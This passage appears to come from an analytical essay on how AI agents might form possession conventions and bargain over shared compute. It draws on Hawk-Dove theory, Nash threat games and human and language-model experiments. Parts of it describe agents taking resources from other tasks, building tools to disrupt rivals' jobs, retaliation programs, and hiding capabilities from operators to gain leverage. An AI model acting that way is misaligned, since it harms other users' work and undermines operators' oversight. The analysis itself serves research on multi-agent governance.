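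## Conventions of possession that arise without an authority

Agents may also meet where no operator or registrar decides who holds what. For example, two companies' agents might both use a free public service with limited capacity and no quotas. They could still come to respect each other's holdings by convention, because each expects the others to do so. Animals and people often do this, and there is a reasonably good theory of when it works. There is much less evidence on AI agents, and most of it concerns conventions about names or contributions, not possession.

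### Hume's rowers

Hume compared property to two people rowing a boat across a river without having promised each other anything. *Hume on Property* (2022), a set of Pomona College course notes, explains that each rower likes it best when both row, but would rather sit still than row alone. So both rowing and both sitting are stable, and once the two are rowing, each continues because the other does. Hume thought stable possession works the same way. I leave your goods alone because I expect you to leave mine alone, and we are both better off than if we kept taking from each other.

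Hobbes would have replied that it is better still to take from someone who leaves your goods alone. If so, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and everyone takes. Hume set that case aside because he thought the victim would soon start taking too. Pomona College's notes leave open whether he was justified. His assumption seems reasonable for agents A and B if they share a machine every day, because A can respond to a theft on Monday by taking B's hours on Tuesday. It seems much less reasonable for an agent that someone starts for a single task and then deletes.

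The convention also requires moderate scarcity. If A and B each need the whole machine tonight or their tasks fail, no rule gives both of them a reason to comply, and if there is spare capacity for everyone, they don't need a rule. In a large group, one theft doesn't bring down the property rules, so each member can steal and still benefit from them. Hume thought that a state had to step in at this point. It also doesn't follow from his argument that a convention among AI agents would protect people's holdings as well as the agents' own.

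### The Hawk-Dove game

In the 1970s, the biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleagues modeled contests between animals as a game called Hawk-Dove. The economist Robert Sugden later applied it to people, with learning in place of natural selection. *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2020) reviews this theory before testing it.

Suppose A and B both want the same 40 GPU-hours that are free tonight. Each can play Hawk, which means fighting for them, or Dove, which means backing down if the other fights. Two Doves share the hours. If both play Hawk, each is equally likely to win, and the loser suffers damage worth 60 hours, such as corrupted jobs. Each therefore gets an average of 40/2 − 60/2 = −10 hours from a fight.

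| | B plays Hawk | B plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Hawk | −10 each | A 40, B 0 |
| A plays Dove | A 0, B 40 | 20 each |

If nothing distinguishes the two agents, neither knows whether to expect a fight. When B fights with probability p, A averages 40 − 50p hours by fighting and 20 − 20p by yielding. These are equal when p is 2/3. If agents fight less often than this, fighting gains an agent more hours than yielding, so they learn to fight more, and the reverse happens if they fight more often. So each fights two thirds of the time, four meetings in nine end in a fight, and each agent averages only 6.7 hours.

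Now suppose that one agent is already using the machine when the other arrives, and that each is first half the time. If both follow the rule "owner fights, intruder yields", the owner gets 40 and the intruder gets nothing, so each averages 20. Neither can gain by breaking the rule. An intruder that fought would average −10 instead of 0, and an owner that offered to share would get 20 instead of 40. Two agents that always shared would also average 20, but either could gain by fighting.

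The opposite rule, "intruder fights, owner yields", is just as stable and gives the same average, as swapping the two roles in the argument above shows. But under this rule nobody keeps anything for long, so a job that needs the machine for three nights may never finish. Biologists have suggested this as one reason animals hardly ever follow it. Fabbri and colleagues cite a survey of 100 papers that found 84 species in which owners fight and intruders yield, and only one that does the opposite. Another suggested reason is that the holder has already done the work of settling in. Similarly, an agent that has loaded its model and data onto a machine would have to load them again elsewhere.

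### What makes a good cue

In theory, the agents could use a color or a coin toss as their cue instead of possession, and it would work just as well provided both agents can see it. If each agent is wrong one time in ten about which of them is the owner, 9% of meetings end in a fight because the owner judges correctly and the intruder also thinks it is the owner. The average then falls from 20 hours to 17.3. If each agent is wrong more than about 21% of the time, the rule fails, because an agent that believes it is the intruder does better by fighting.

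The cue should also be unrelated to strength. With these payoffs, an intruder facing an owner that fights back should yield if its chance of winning is below 60%. If B's chance rises to 80%, it gains 20 hours on average by attacking, and A does better to leave, whoever was there first. A rule that the stronger agent gets the hours could prevent fights, but it would give each agent a reason to build up its capacity to threaten the other.

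First possession may be less neutral among AI agents than it looks. An agent that can start a thousand copies of itself can reach every free machine before its rivals do, so being first becomes a sign of how many resources an agent already has.

A cue that always favors the same side also causes trouble because, as the biologist Alan Grafen pointed out, consistent losers eventually have no reason to respect it. If B is always the intruder, it gets nothing. It will still yield if losing a fight would set it back 60 hours. But if B's task will fail anyway without the machine, it has less to lose. If defeat would set it back only 30 hours, B would gain an average of 5 hours by fighting, instead of nothing by yielding.

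### Defending a right at a loss

An owner that meets a determined intruder does better by yielding, which gets it 0, than by fighting, which gets it −10. The convention therefore works only if intruders believe that owners will fight anyway. The economist David Friedman's *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994), the first full statement of his argument, explains why they might.

In Friedman's example, your neighbor announces that he will throw his trash over your fence. Dealing with it would cost you $10 to $20 a week in time and effort, and getting the city to stop him would cost considerably more. He then offers to refrain for $5 a week. Friedman expects you to refuse, and to spend far more than $5 a week on stopping him. If you paid, he and others could think of many more ways to charge you for leaving you alone. If you are known to resist, they mostly won't try, so you seldom bear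 the cost of resisting.

The neighbor could try the same tactic and commit himself to dumping trash until you pay. Friedman thinks you wouldn't believe him, because a payment of zero is a focal point, a solution that parties converge on because it stands out to all of them. A payment of $5 doesn't stand out, since if you would pay $5, you might as well pay $6. On Friedman's account, your rights are whatever you (or others on your behalf) are successfully committed to defend. People only need to know which rights the others claim, and those claims mustn't conflict, so they don't need a government or any shared morality. He explains Britain's war over the Falkland Islands in the same way. It would have been far cheaper to resettle the islanders and support them for life, but "defend our boundaries" was a focal point and "defend our boundaries except when Argentina invades the Falklands" was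 not.

For A, this means refusing when B asks for two hours a day to leave A's jobs alone, even if protecting them uses five hours a day. If A agreed, ten other agents could make the same demand, and A would lose 20 more hours a day.

The argument depends on there being only one focal point. On a cluster where A has been using 40 hours and B 20, current use stands out, but so does an equal split of 30 each. If A commits to defending its 40 hours and B commits to getting 30, both commitments are believable and the agents fight. What stands out also depends on who is choosing. Friedman asks which number two people would pick from a list if they hoped to match. Many would choose 100, but two mathematicians might both choose 2, the only even prime. Agents built on different models could fail to coordinate because different options stand out to them.

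### Experiments with people

Fabbri and colleagues tested whether people really use possession as their cue. They put 474 participants, mostly students in Rome, into groups of six who played Hawk-Dove in changing pairs for 30 rounds. The prize was 50 tokens. If both players fought, each lost 25, and if both yielded, each got 15, because sharing had a cost. The instructions avoided words such as "property" and "owner". Each group played one of five versions:

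- a computer gave the tokens to one player at random
- the player who first found a hidden code got the tokens
- the player who positioned more on-screen sliders in a minute got the tokens
- nobody held the tokens, and a computer labeled one player red and the other blue at random
- nobody held the tokens, and the player who found the code first got a particular color label

Participants who had earned their tokens defended them most often, and pairs followed the rule "owner fights, intruder yields" most often in the slider version. Relative to that version, the statistical model's estimates for following the rule were −0.12 with the earned label, −0.14 with tokens from the code hunt, −0.38 with the random gift and −0.64 with the random label. Pairs followed the rule significantly more often with the earned label than with the random gift, even though the label's holder possessed nothing.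 Only one of the 15 groups with random labels settled clearly on a single rule.

So a cue that theory predicts should work often failed, and merit seems to have mattered at least as much as possession. Possession did affect which rule people chose, since groups with random labels followed the opposite rule significantly more often than groups in any other version, including the one with random gifts. The participants had all grown up with property law, so they may have already learned to respect possession. An operator could try to use the merit finding by tying holdings to work done, but agents might then compete to look busy, as users did when a search company gave dedicated machines to whoever kept them in use.

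Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, asked whether efficiency depends on anyone owning the good. According to the Coase theorem, if bargaining is costless, contracts are enforceable, and everyone is rational and knows what goods are worth to the others, goods end up with whoever values them most, regardless of who owned them first. The theorem normally assumes secure property rights, which Bar-Gill and Engel removed.

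In an experiment in Hamburg, 216 participants played in pairs, and each received 40 units of money. A token was worth 30 to one player in each pair and nothing to the other, who could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the baseline version, the player who had no use for the token owned it and could sell it. In the second, the player who valued the token already had it, but the other could take it unless paid not to. In the third, the token was worthless unless the two reached an agreement.

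| | Offers to let the high-value player have the token | Accepted | Average price asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value player owns the token | 36 | 28 | 21.0 |
| Low-value player may take it | 36 | 28 | 20.0 |
| Token is worthless without a deal | 33 | 28 | 19.0 |

None of the differences was significant, though with 36 pairs in each version the experiment could have missed all but a fairly large effect. Calling the taking "stealing" made no significant difference by itself either. The average demand fell significantly only when participants had earned the token and the instructions also called the taking stealing. It was then 17.9, compared with 20.8 when the seller had earned and owned the token.

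Bar-Gill and Engel conclude that property rights have a limited effect on efficiency. For someone establishing entitlements among AI agents, the prices in their experiment are more worrying than the number of deals. The power to take a token was worth almost as much as owning it, and a player who already had the token paid two thirds of its value to keep it. Players received the power to take for free. If they had been able to buy it, they would have had good reason to spend money on it, and the number of deals would not have shown this waste. The experiment also had an authority, because a taker who accepted payment had to keep the bargain.

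Respect for possession seems to have been weak in Hamburg. In a follow-up game where one player could take the other's token, 102 of 108 did. This was partly because they had to take everything or nothing, but their victims also couldn't fight back, unlike owners in Rome. Perhaps people yield to an owner more because they expect resistance than because they respect property.

### Why the opposite rule can win

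In both experiments, the experimenters decided who met whom. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018) simulates agents that choose whom to approach. In each round, every agent visits another and the two play Hawk-Dove. Agents learn by repeating what has worked before. They learn whom to visit, and they learn how to behave as a host separately from how to behave as a visitor.

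If agents visit each other at random and hosts and visitors have the same payoffs, the rule that the host fights and the visitor yields emerges as often as the reverse. If agents can learn whom to visit, the visitor usually fights and the host yields. This starts when some agent happens to yield as a host. Visitors do well there, so they come back more often and learn to fight, which teaches the host to yield even more reliably. Eventually this host visits another agent that yields, and learns to fight when visiting. The rest of the population then picks up the same pattern. Foley and colleagues got this result in populations of 20 to 2,000 agents, and even when hosts had somewhat more to gain from fighting than visitors did.

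These hosts never lose their homes for good, and the model leaves out severe scarcity. In *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022), Rory Smead and Patrick Forber explain what this means for Hume's theory. Respect for ownership would be a true convention when the stakes are low, but it rarely evolves under those conditions. It becomes common when the stakes are high, but is then no longer conventional, because the resource is worth defending whatever rule the others follow.

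AI agents can often choose whom to approach. If B needs extra hours and can ask ten agents, it will learn to press the ones that give way, and so will the other agents. An agent trained to be accommodating could give away most of its allotment, so it may need instructions to defend its holdings, much as Friedman's homeowner does. This is only a plausible risk, because the simulated agents learned by a far simpler method than any language model.

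### Conventions among language models

The best-known work on conventions among language models concerns names. In the naming game, agents meet in random pairs, and each proposes a name from a list, trying to match the other's. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) reported that groups of agents settle on one name without central direction, and that a committed minority that always proposes a different name can overturn the group's choice. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that the agents in that study were otherwise alike. Other critics suspected that the models were repeating experiments described in their training data.

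In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the game on 12 open-weight models, with groups of 24 agents choosing from ten names. Ten of the models usually reached a convention. The agents had all seen the names in the same order, so Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own order. Seven of the eight models tested this way still converged every time, though they took about one and a half to two and a half times as long. They were still at least twice as fast as simple programmed agents, apparently because copies of the same model tend to choose the same names, which gives them shared focal points in Friedman's sense. Agents built on different models may not have that advantage.

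The conventions could be fragile. When Bin Tareaf laid out the agents' character descriptions as a table instead of a sentence, one model's agreement rate fell from 90% to zero.

In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of between 21% and 25% was enough to change the convention. Bin Tareaf found that seven of the models required a minority of between 20% and 40%, while two did not change even at 40%. If possession norms behaved similarly, a company that ran a third of the agents on a service might be able to change who yields to whom by instructing its own agents. However, holders would probably resist more than these agents did, because they could lose what they hold, while the agents lost nothing when their group changed its preferred name.

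Other studies give agents something to compete for. An early one, *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), placed language-model agents in a world with limited resources inspired by Hobbes's political theory, according to *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025).

### Measuring what agents expect

Agents that leave each other's files alone may do so because they expect the same in return, or because they haven't needed the space. Only the first counts as a convention, and observers can't tell the two apart from behavior alone. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) therefore asked agents about their expectations. Twelve agents played in groups of four for 20 rounds, and each decided how much of an allowance of ten to put into a common fund. After every round, the agents privately reported how much they thought members typically contributed and how much members ought to contribute.

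The agents came to agree on both what was typical and what was proper to contribute, but more closely on what was typical. In groups that could talk before contributing, the standard deviation of answers fell from 0.85 to 0.10 for typical contributions and from 1.01 to 0.32 for proper ones. In three of the four models, agents also moved their next contribution toward what they had said was proper. When Muralidharan and colleagues replaced four agents after round 20 with newcomers that had a lower standard, the newcomers took five rounds to almost adopt the group's level. The same replacement after only ten rounds left a lasting gap, so older norms seem to withstand disruption better.

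The method would work for possession too. One could ask A whether it expects B to leave A's 40 hours alone, and whether it thinks B should. But asking these questions can change the behavior they are meant to measure. Asking about expectations raised average contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 out of ten, depending on the model, partly because agents saw their earlier answers when they next decided. The models were also small and old, and an agent's answer may not reflect what it plans to do.

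### Whether the agents have anything at stake

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, doubt that groups of language models can have norms, in the sense of rules that restrain agents who could do better by breaking them. A language model learned to predict text, and a predictor neither gains nor loses from the events it predicts. They conclude that such agents can describe cooperation fluently without having had a reason to defect.

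In a pilot, 540 agents from three model families drew on shared stocks in groups of four. In one version, each agent began with a reserve of 50 and paid 20 in each of eight periods, so it had to draw at least 13.75 a period on average to survive. Between 22% and 32% of these agents went bankrupt, depending on the model. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that failed had drawn 13.4 a period on average, just under the minimum. No agent in any version said afterwards that it would take as much as it could regardless of the others.

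Downes and colleagues concede that there was no group interest for this apparent self-sacrifice to serve. The simulation always granted requests in full, and no agent could affect another. The agents may have been acting out the story of a threatened commons and ignoring the simulation's actual rules. If so, an agent might also defend its holdings, or respect another's, merely because that fits the story in its prompt, and a small change to the story could end the convention.

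The argument is less convincing for agents whose developers also trained them to complete tasks, which rewards results. In Xie and colleagues' tests, agents that needed an occupied resource often took it from another task. That task lost the resource whether or not the agents had anything at stake in a deeper sense. A convention only requires agents to change their plans when they expect resistance, and researchers can test that directly.

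### Possession of things that agents can copy

Hawk-Dove assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss. This is true of GPU-hours and disk space, but not of most software. If B copies A's dataset, both have it. When A loses nothing from the copying, as with freely shared code, the situation resembles Hume's case of great abundance, and the agents don't need a rule.

Conventions of possession work less well when something is valuable because only one agent has it. Suppose a dataset is worth 40 to A while it stays secret, and 15 to each agent once both have it. If B copies it, B gains 15 and A loses 25. A can't regain sole possession by fighting, because even if A forces B to delete its copy, A can't be sure there isn't another. Copying may also leave no trace, so A can't tell whether B is respecting the convention and has little reason to rely on it. Bar-Gill and Engel use a secret as an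 example of a good that can become worthless unless the parties make a contract about it, and they based the third version of their experiment on this idea.

For AI agents, possession could sensibly mean control of something that only one agent can use at a time, such as a slot on a machine, the signing key for an account or permission to change the official version of a file. Access controls and contracts probably protect secret data better than any convention would.

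### What a direct test would involve

*Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 language model configurations and 108 people in China divided 100 points of ownership among the claimants in 42 disputes over everyday things. On average, a model's answers were about as close to a person's as two people's were to each other, but the models divided ownership more evenly. In one case, someone uncovers a piece of amber, a wave washes it away before she can pick it up, and another person later finds and takes it. People typically gave the second finder all 100 points, while one group of models gave 40 and the other gave 70.

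Such compromises may be fair, but they are a poor basis for a convention about who yields. If two agents each assign themselves 60% of the claim to a machine, both may fight for it. When a dispute mentioned that others regarded the later holder as the owner, the models gave that holder 16 more points on average, while people gave slightly fewer. Publicizing an entitlement could therefore help establish it among AI agents, if they act on such judgments. Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether they do.

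Their paper also cites a simulation of possession norms by Flentge, Polani and Uthmann (2001). Foley and colleagues' simulated agents learned whether to yield to a host, but they were much simpler than today's agents. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the task that already held the resource couldn't resist or retaliate, so the agents had no opportunity to develop a convention.

Researchers could adapt the Rome experiment for language-model agents. Pairs of agents would compete repeatedly for real computer time that both need for their own tasks and one is already using. Some groups should mix models from different developers, since copies of one model may agree too easily. The researchers should also vary the wording and the order in which they list the agents, and ask only some groups about their expectations. In some rounds, the holder should be unable to fight back. If intruders yield only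 when the holder can resist, the agents will stop respecting a holding once its owner becomes too weak to defend it.

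## Keeping threats out of the baseline

Suppose agents A and B both accept that A has 40 GPU-hours a day and B has 20, but their settlement still depends on how much damage each could do to the other's jobs. Then the entitlements are not fully recognized, and each has a reason to spend resources on being able to do more damage.

### Nash's threat game

Nash's 1950 paper took the disagreement point as given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cases where the parties choose it. Each party first commits to a threat, which it will carry out only if the talks fail. The two threats fix the disagreement point, and the parties divide the gains over that point by the Nash solution. Each therefore picks the threat that leads to its best settlement, even if carrying it out would hurt. In equilibrium, neither can improve its settlement by changing only its own threat.

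*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates this with two hot-dog vendors. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. The beach has 200 customers a day and the airport has 80, and vendors in the same place share the customers equally. If they can't agree, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Their combined earnings are highest, at $680, when vendor 1 works the beach and vendor 2 works the airport. Splitting the extra $280 equally gives them $440 and $240, so vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160 a day to stay away from the beach.

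As with the GPU-hours, you can get a better deal by lowering the other side's fallback as well as by raising your own. If vendor 2 found a free way to ruin $200 worth of vendor 1's sales a day, wherever vendor 1 went, the two would settle at $340 each. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor notes in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that this rewards everyone for inventing nastier ways to hurt each other.

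A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the player who makes it. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives an example in which two players get 3 each if they look after themselves, and the Nash solution from that baseline gives them 4 each. Player 2 can also take an action that lowers its own payoff by 1 and player 1's by 6. If player 2 threatens to do this, the disagreement point becomes −3 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, and they settle at 2.5 and 4.75. Player 1 ends up with less than the 3 it would have had without any negotiation or threats.

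The model assumes that parties can bind themselves to carry out such threats, which people often can't. AI agents might find it easier, for example if a principal can show the other side its agent's instructions. Repeated dealings may also help. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) applies similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem. *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game* (Houba and Bolt, 1997) models the bargaining over time, but recovers Nash's results only by adding further assumptions.

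Nash also defended this solution with a set of conditions, one of which is that taking away some of a party's options can't improve its result. Kalai and Kalai use a similar condition and argue that an arbiter should reward, or at least not punish, a party for revealing more options.

Diffractor thinks this is the condition to give up. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If the car had a wheel, opponents would demand that this driver swerve sometimes, so the extra option hurts the driver. Similarly, you might pay a lot to someone who was about to harm you through no choice of their own, but not to someone who could simply decide against it. A commenter replied that a driver with a wheel can still adopt a policy of going straight,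 which is true, but the policy only helps if opponents give in to it.

### Outside options and the means to harm

B can improve its settlement as much by acquiring a way to disrupt A's jobs as by renting machines elsewhere. But if the talks fail, the rented machines get more work done, while the disruption only destroys some of A's work.

Even outside options can be wasteful if B reserves machines it never means to use, just to strengthen its position. One way to discourage this is to count an outside option only if it is better than the deal, as with the rival offers for Aruna's house. Ray and Vohra (2024) do something similar in a theory of bargaining where smaller groups can make their own deals. The groups' alternatives limit which outcomes are possible but, unlike disagreement points, aren't subtracted before the parties divide the gains.

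### Would the investment pay if nobody gave in?

One test of whether an investment is meant as a threat is whether it would still benefit the investor if the other party couldn't be influenced. If B spends the equivalent of 6 hours a day to rent machines that do 10 hours of work, B comes out 4 hours ahead no matter what A does. But if B spends 3 hours a day on a tool for disrupting A's jobs, B gains only if A makes concessions.

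Diffractor applies much the same test to fallbacks. A fallback should be taken seriously if it is a party's best response once negotiations have broken down, but not if the party chose it only because the other side would give in. In the two-player example, this test rules out the harmful act and leaves each player with a fallback of 3.

The test doesn't rule out every harmful action. If vendor 1 is at the beach, vendor 2 costs it $300 a day by going there too. But vendor 2 earns $100 there instead of $80 at the airport, so it would go anyway. Whether vendor 1 should have to pay vendor 2 to stay away depends on who is entitled to use the beach. If vendor 1 had the sole right to it, the two would earn $600 and $80 without a deal, and vendor 2 couldn't charge vendor 1 for staying away.

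Theft can also pass this test. If B can take 10 of A's hours by using up 4 of its own, it gains 6 without any concession from A, just as Buchanan's skilled thief does better by stealing. So the test works only alongside entitlements, which rule out taking what belongs to someone else.

Many investments have more than one use. Suppose B spends 6 hours a day running a scanner that finds security flaws, which saves 8 hours' worth of its own jobs. The scanner passes the test, but it can also find flaws in A's jobs. Banning it would leave B's own jobs unprotected. The operator could instead let B keep the scanner and set a baseline that counts the 8 hours it protects but not the damage it could do to A. Applying the test to each additional unit also helps, because if one scanner is enough to protect B's jobs, a second is useful only as a threat.

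An agent can also pass the test by changing what it wants, as the same commenter on Diffractor's post suggested. If B's principal instructed B to value A's failures for their own sake, B would want to wreck A's jobs whether or not A gave in. Applying the test to the principal's interests is therefore safer than applying it to the agent's stated goals. Even this fails if the principals are business rivals, because B's principal may profit when A's work goes wrong.

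Diffractor acknowledges that the test usually leaves many possible fallbacks, with no principled basis for choosing between them. Recognized entitlements can provide that basis by setting A's starting point at 40 and B's at 20.

### How much arming entitlements prevent

A simple model shows how the incentive to acquire threat capacity falls as entitlements count for more. It is only an illustration, and nobody has estimated its numbers for real agents. Suppose n agents divide something worth V. Their bargaining gives entitlements a weight w between 0 and 1, and gives threat capacity the rest. Agent i has an entitlement share eᵢ and spends gᵢ on threat capacity, and all the agents together spend G. Agent i ends up with

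V[w·eᵢ + (1 − w)·gᵢ/G] − gᵢ

One more unit of spending costs the agent 1 and brings in (1 − w)V(G − gᵢ)/G². The agent stops where the two are equal. If all n agents spend the same amount g, then G = ng, and the condition becomes (1 − w)V(n − 1)/(n²g) = 1. So each agent spends

g = (1 − w)V(n − 1)/n²

For two agents with equal entitlements and V = 100:

| Weight on entitlements (w) | Each agent spends | Each agent is left with |
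|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 |

The waste is worse in larger groups. When entitlements have no weight, ten agents each spend 9 units on arming, or 90 of the 100 units they are dividing. The entitlement shares don't appear in the formula for spending, so a 60–40 division discourages arming just as much as a 50–50 one. Entitlements have this effect as long as the agents give them weight and threat capacity can't change them.

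Partial recognition still gives agents a reason to acquire threat capacity, though. With w = 0.9, threat capacity decides who gets 10 of the 100 units. If neither agent has any, they share those 10 equally, but if only one agent has some, however little, it takes all 10 and gains 5. If acquiring any threat capacity took more than 5 units' worth of resources, neither agent would start. Strict access controls can therefore compensate when agents only partly respect entitlements.

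### Division rules that give threats less weight

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies whether the choice of bargaining rule affects how much people arm when they can't make an enforceable agreement to limit arms. In the model, two parties claim the same piece of land. Each also has land and labor of its own that nobody can take. Each first divides its labor between making guns and producing goods. They can then fight, with the winner taking all the disputed land, or divide it by a rule they both expect to follow. More guns give a party a better chance of winning. The guns can also stand for lawyers or lobbying.

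Each extra piece of land adds less butter than the one before, so both parties prefer a guaranteed share of the land to the same percentage chance of winning all of it. Both can therefore gain by settling. A party's threat payoff is what it would get on average by fighting. Its ideal payoff is the most it could get in a settlement the other side would still accept.

Anbarci and colleagues compared three rules. Suppose a share s of a machine is worth 10√s to either of two agents, A and B, and A has a 60% chance of winning a fight for the whole machine. Their expected payoffs from fighting, the threat payoffs, are 6 for A and 4 for B. B would settle for 16% of the machine, so A's ideal payoff is the value of the other 84%, about 9.2. A would settle for 36%, so B's ideal payoff is the value of the other 64%, which is 8.

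| Rule | What it makes equal | A's share of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | Each side's gain over its threat payoff | 64% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The fraction each side gets of its largest possible gain | 61% |
| Equal sacrifice | How far each side falls short of its ideal payoff | 58% |

If the agents had equal chances of winning, each would get half under all three rules. A's military advantage therefore raises its share by 14 percentage points under split the surplus but only 8 under equal sacrifice.

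Anbarci and colleagues prove that two parties who start with the same land and labor arm most under split the surplus, less under Kalai–Smorodinsky and least under equal sacrifice. Their payoffs rank in the opposite order, so both do best under equal sacrifice, the rule least sensitive to threats.

The proof compares what a party gains and loses by making one more gun. Identical parties each end up with half the land under every rule, and a gun takes the same labor, so the rules can differ only in how much land an extra gun brings. Under the split-the-surplus rule, a gun directly raises your threat payoff and lowers your rival's. Under the equal-sacrifice rule, it helps only through the ideal payoffs, because a weaker rival would settle for less land. This effect is smaller because you already have a lot of land at your ideal payoff, so a little more is worth less to you than it would be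 to your rival. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the effect is a weighted average of the other two.

The proof doesn't cover unequal parties. In simulations, Anbarci and colleagues found that equal sacrifice was still best for both sides unless the inequality was substantial, in which case sometimes no rule was best for both. Neither of the other two rules was ever best for both sides.

The ranking also depends on diminishing returns. If A and B value every GPU-hour the same, all three rules give the same division. Kalai and Kalai find that the major bargaining and arbitration solutions also coincide when parties can freely pay each other. In that case, switching rules wouldn't stop B from acquiring threat capacity, but giving entitlements more weight would. Where the choice of rule matters, agents need to adopt one before either arms, because afterwards the stronger agent would prefer to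 split the surplus.

### When a rule supports peace with no arming

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) adds trade to this kind of model and uses the Nash solution instead of Kalai–Smorodinsky. Two countries each start with the same amount of a resource and turn some of it into arms. The rest goes into a common pool, which they fight over or divide. A country's chance of winning is its share of all arms, as in the formula above. War rules out trade, but after a peaceful division each country makes a product that the other doesn't, and both gain by trading.

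Suppose each country starts with 100 units, and trade makes an equal half of the pool worth 41% more. The model then gives these results:

| | Each country spends on arms | Each country's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| War | 50 | 50 |
| Split the surplus | 41 | 83 |
| Nash solution | 37 | 90 |
| Equal sacrifice | 31 | 97 |

Under equal sacrifice, the countries stop arming altogether if trade at least doubles the value of half the pool, making that half worth at least as much as the whole pool without trade. Each country's ideal is then to leave the other with enough to trade, so its ideal payoff no longer depends on who would win a war. Arms can't change the division, so neither country has a reason to buy them.

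The split-the-surplus rule gives a less reliable peace. If trade multiplies the value by between two and four, there are two stable outcomes, one with arms and one without. The unarmed outcome is stable because a country that armed alone could take nearly everything but would then have hardly anyone to trade with. If trade multiplies the value by more than four, only the armed outcome is stable, because the rule leaves an unarmed rival enough to keep trade going. The Nash solution always leads to some arming.

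Garfinkel and Syropoulos caution that these results cover a single period. Over a longer time, a country might prefer a war that removed its rival for good.

This suggests that threats are less of a problem among AI agents that need each other's work, such as when one cleans data and the other trains models on it. Two agents that only compete for the same machine have much less to gain from each other, so no rule of this kind is likely to fully stop them from arming.

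### Measuring whether threats still matter

One can test whether entitlements are working by holding them fixed, changing one agent's threat capacity, and measuring how much the agreed split changes. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos' model, the effect of arms on the division also determines how much the parties arm. No one appears to have published an experiment that runs this test with AI agents.

Suppose A keeps 40 hours and B keeps 20 throughout, and the experimenter gives B the power to disrupt 0, 10, 20 or 30 hours of A's work. Both agents know how much power B has. If they fully recognize the entitlements, A should get 60 hours every time. If threats count fully under the Nash solution, A should get 60, 55, 50 and 45 hours, losing half an hour for each hour B can disrupt. If A gets 57 hours when B can disrupt 30, it loses only a tenth of an hour for each hour B can disrupt, so threats have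 about a fifth of their full effect.

A result of zero doesn't prove much by itself, because the agents may be ignoring fallbacks. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, for example, GPT-4o-mini reached the same median house price whichever side was supposed to be strong. The experimenter should also vary the agents' outside options and check that the split moves when an agent's outside option becomes better than the deal.

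Results will also vary by chance. If A's share has a standard deviation of five hours between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a three-hour shift requires about 45 runs at each level. The experimenter should swap the agents' roles and include some large threats, since agents might ignore a small threat but give in to a big one. Letting agents buy threat capacity with their hours is also worthwhile, because an agent that does so presumably expects threats to work.

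Counting only explicit threats would miss much of the problem. Anbarci and colleagues observe that countries often follow a norm against making threats while all keep arming. Agents might likewise agree on fewer hours for A because B can disrupt A's jobs, even if they never mention it.

### Hidden capacity

Both of these models of arming assume that each side knows how much the other has armed. If B has a means of disruption that A never suspects, it can't affect the bargaining, so B has to reveal it or hint at it to benefit. But B can also benefit from suspicion alone. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B can disrupt 30 of A's hours, A's expected fallback drops from 40 hours to 25, and the two settle at 52.5 and 47.5. B gains 7.5 hours, even if it can't disrupt anything.

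An agent that can't carry out threats may prefer to stay vague about what it can do. If the operator can verify agents' capabilities, it should inspect every agent routinely, so that none can gain by refusing inspection.

The sensitivity test won't find hidden capacity, because it varies only the capacity the experimenter knows about. The operator could instead have testers try to disrupt A's jobs using only B's access. It could also compare the resources B uses with the work B completes. In the illustrative model, two agents spend half their gross shares on threat capacity when entitlements have no weight, which should be easy to notice. At w = 0.9 they spend 5%, which could pass for ordinary waste.

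### Threats presented as defense

Anbarci and colleagues point out that Japan has "self-defense" forces even though its constitution renounces war and says that the country will never maintain armed forces. AI agents could likewise describe their own threat capacity as self-defense. Some defenses are harmless, such as making backups or restricting access to files, which protect B's jobs and can't hurt A.

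Retaliation is harder to judge. Suppose B sets up a program that deletes ten of A's jobs whenever A interrupts one of B's. The program benefits B only if it changes A's behavior, so it fails the test of whether an investment would be worthwhile if nobody gave in. But so does the spending of Friedman's homeowner, who pays more to stop his neighbor from dumping trash than it would cost to buy him off. A test that banned all deterrence would deprive agents of a useful way to protect what they hold.

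A useful test is therefore what triggers the retaliation. If the program acts only when A interferes with B's 20 hours, A can avoid all harm by respecting B's entitlement and can still refuse any deal it dislikes. If it also acts when A rejects an offer, it is a threat.

This distinction depends on the agents agreeing about who holds what. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* notes that the difference between extortion and fair trade depends on which outcome counts as the default. If A and B both claim the same ten hours, each can describe its own retaliation as defense and will see the other's as a threat.

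B could also change the program's trigger later, so the operator should prefer backups and access controls where they are enough. Where they aren't, the operator can have someone else carry out the penalties, or limit retaliation to the amount of the loss. It can also run the sensitivity test with and without B's program. If A accepts fewer hours when B has the program, it is working as a threat, even if B calls it something else.

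## Choosing the date at which holdings are fixed

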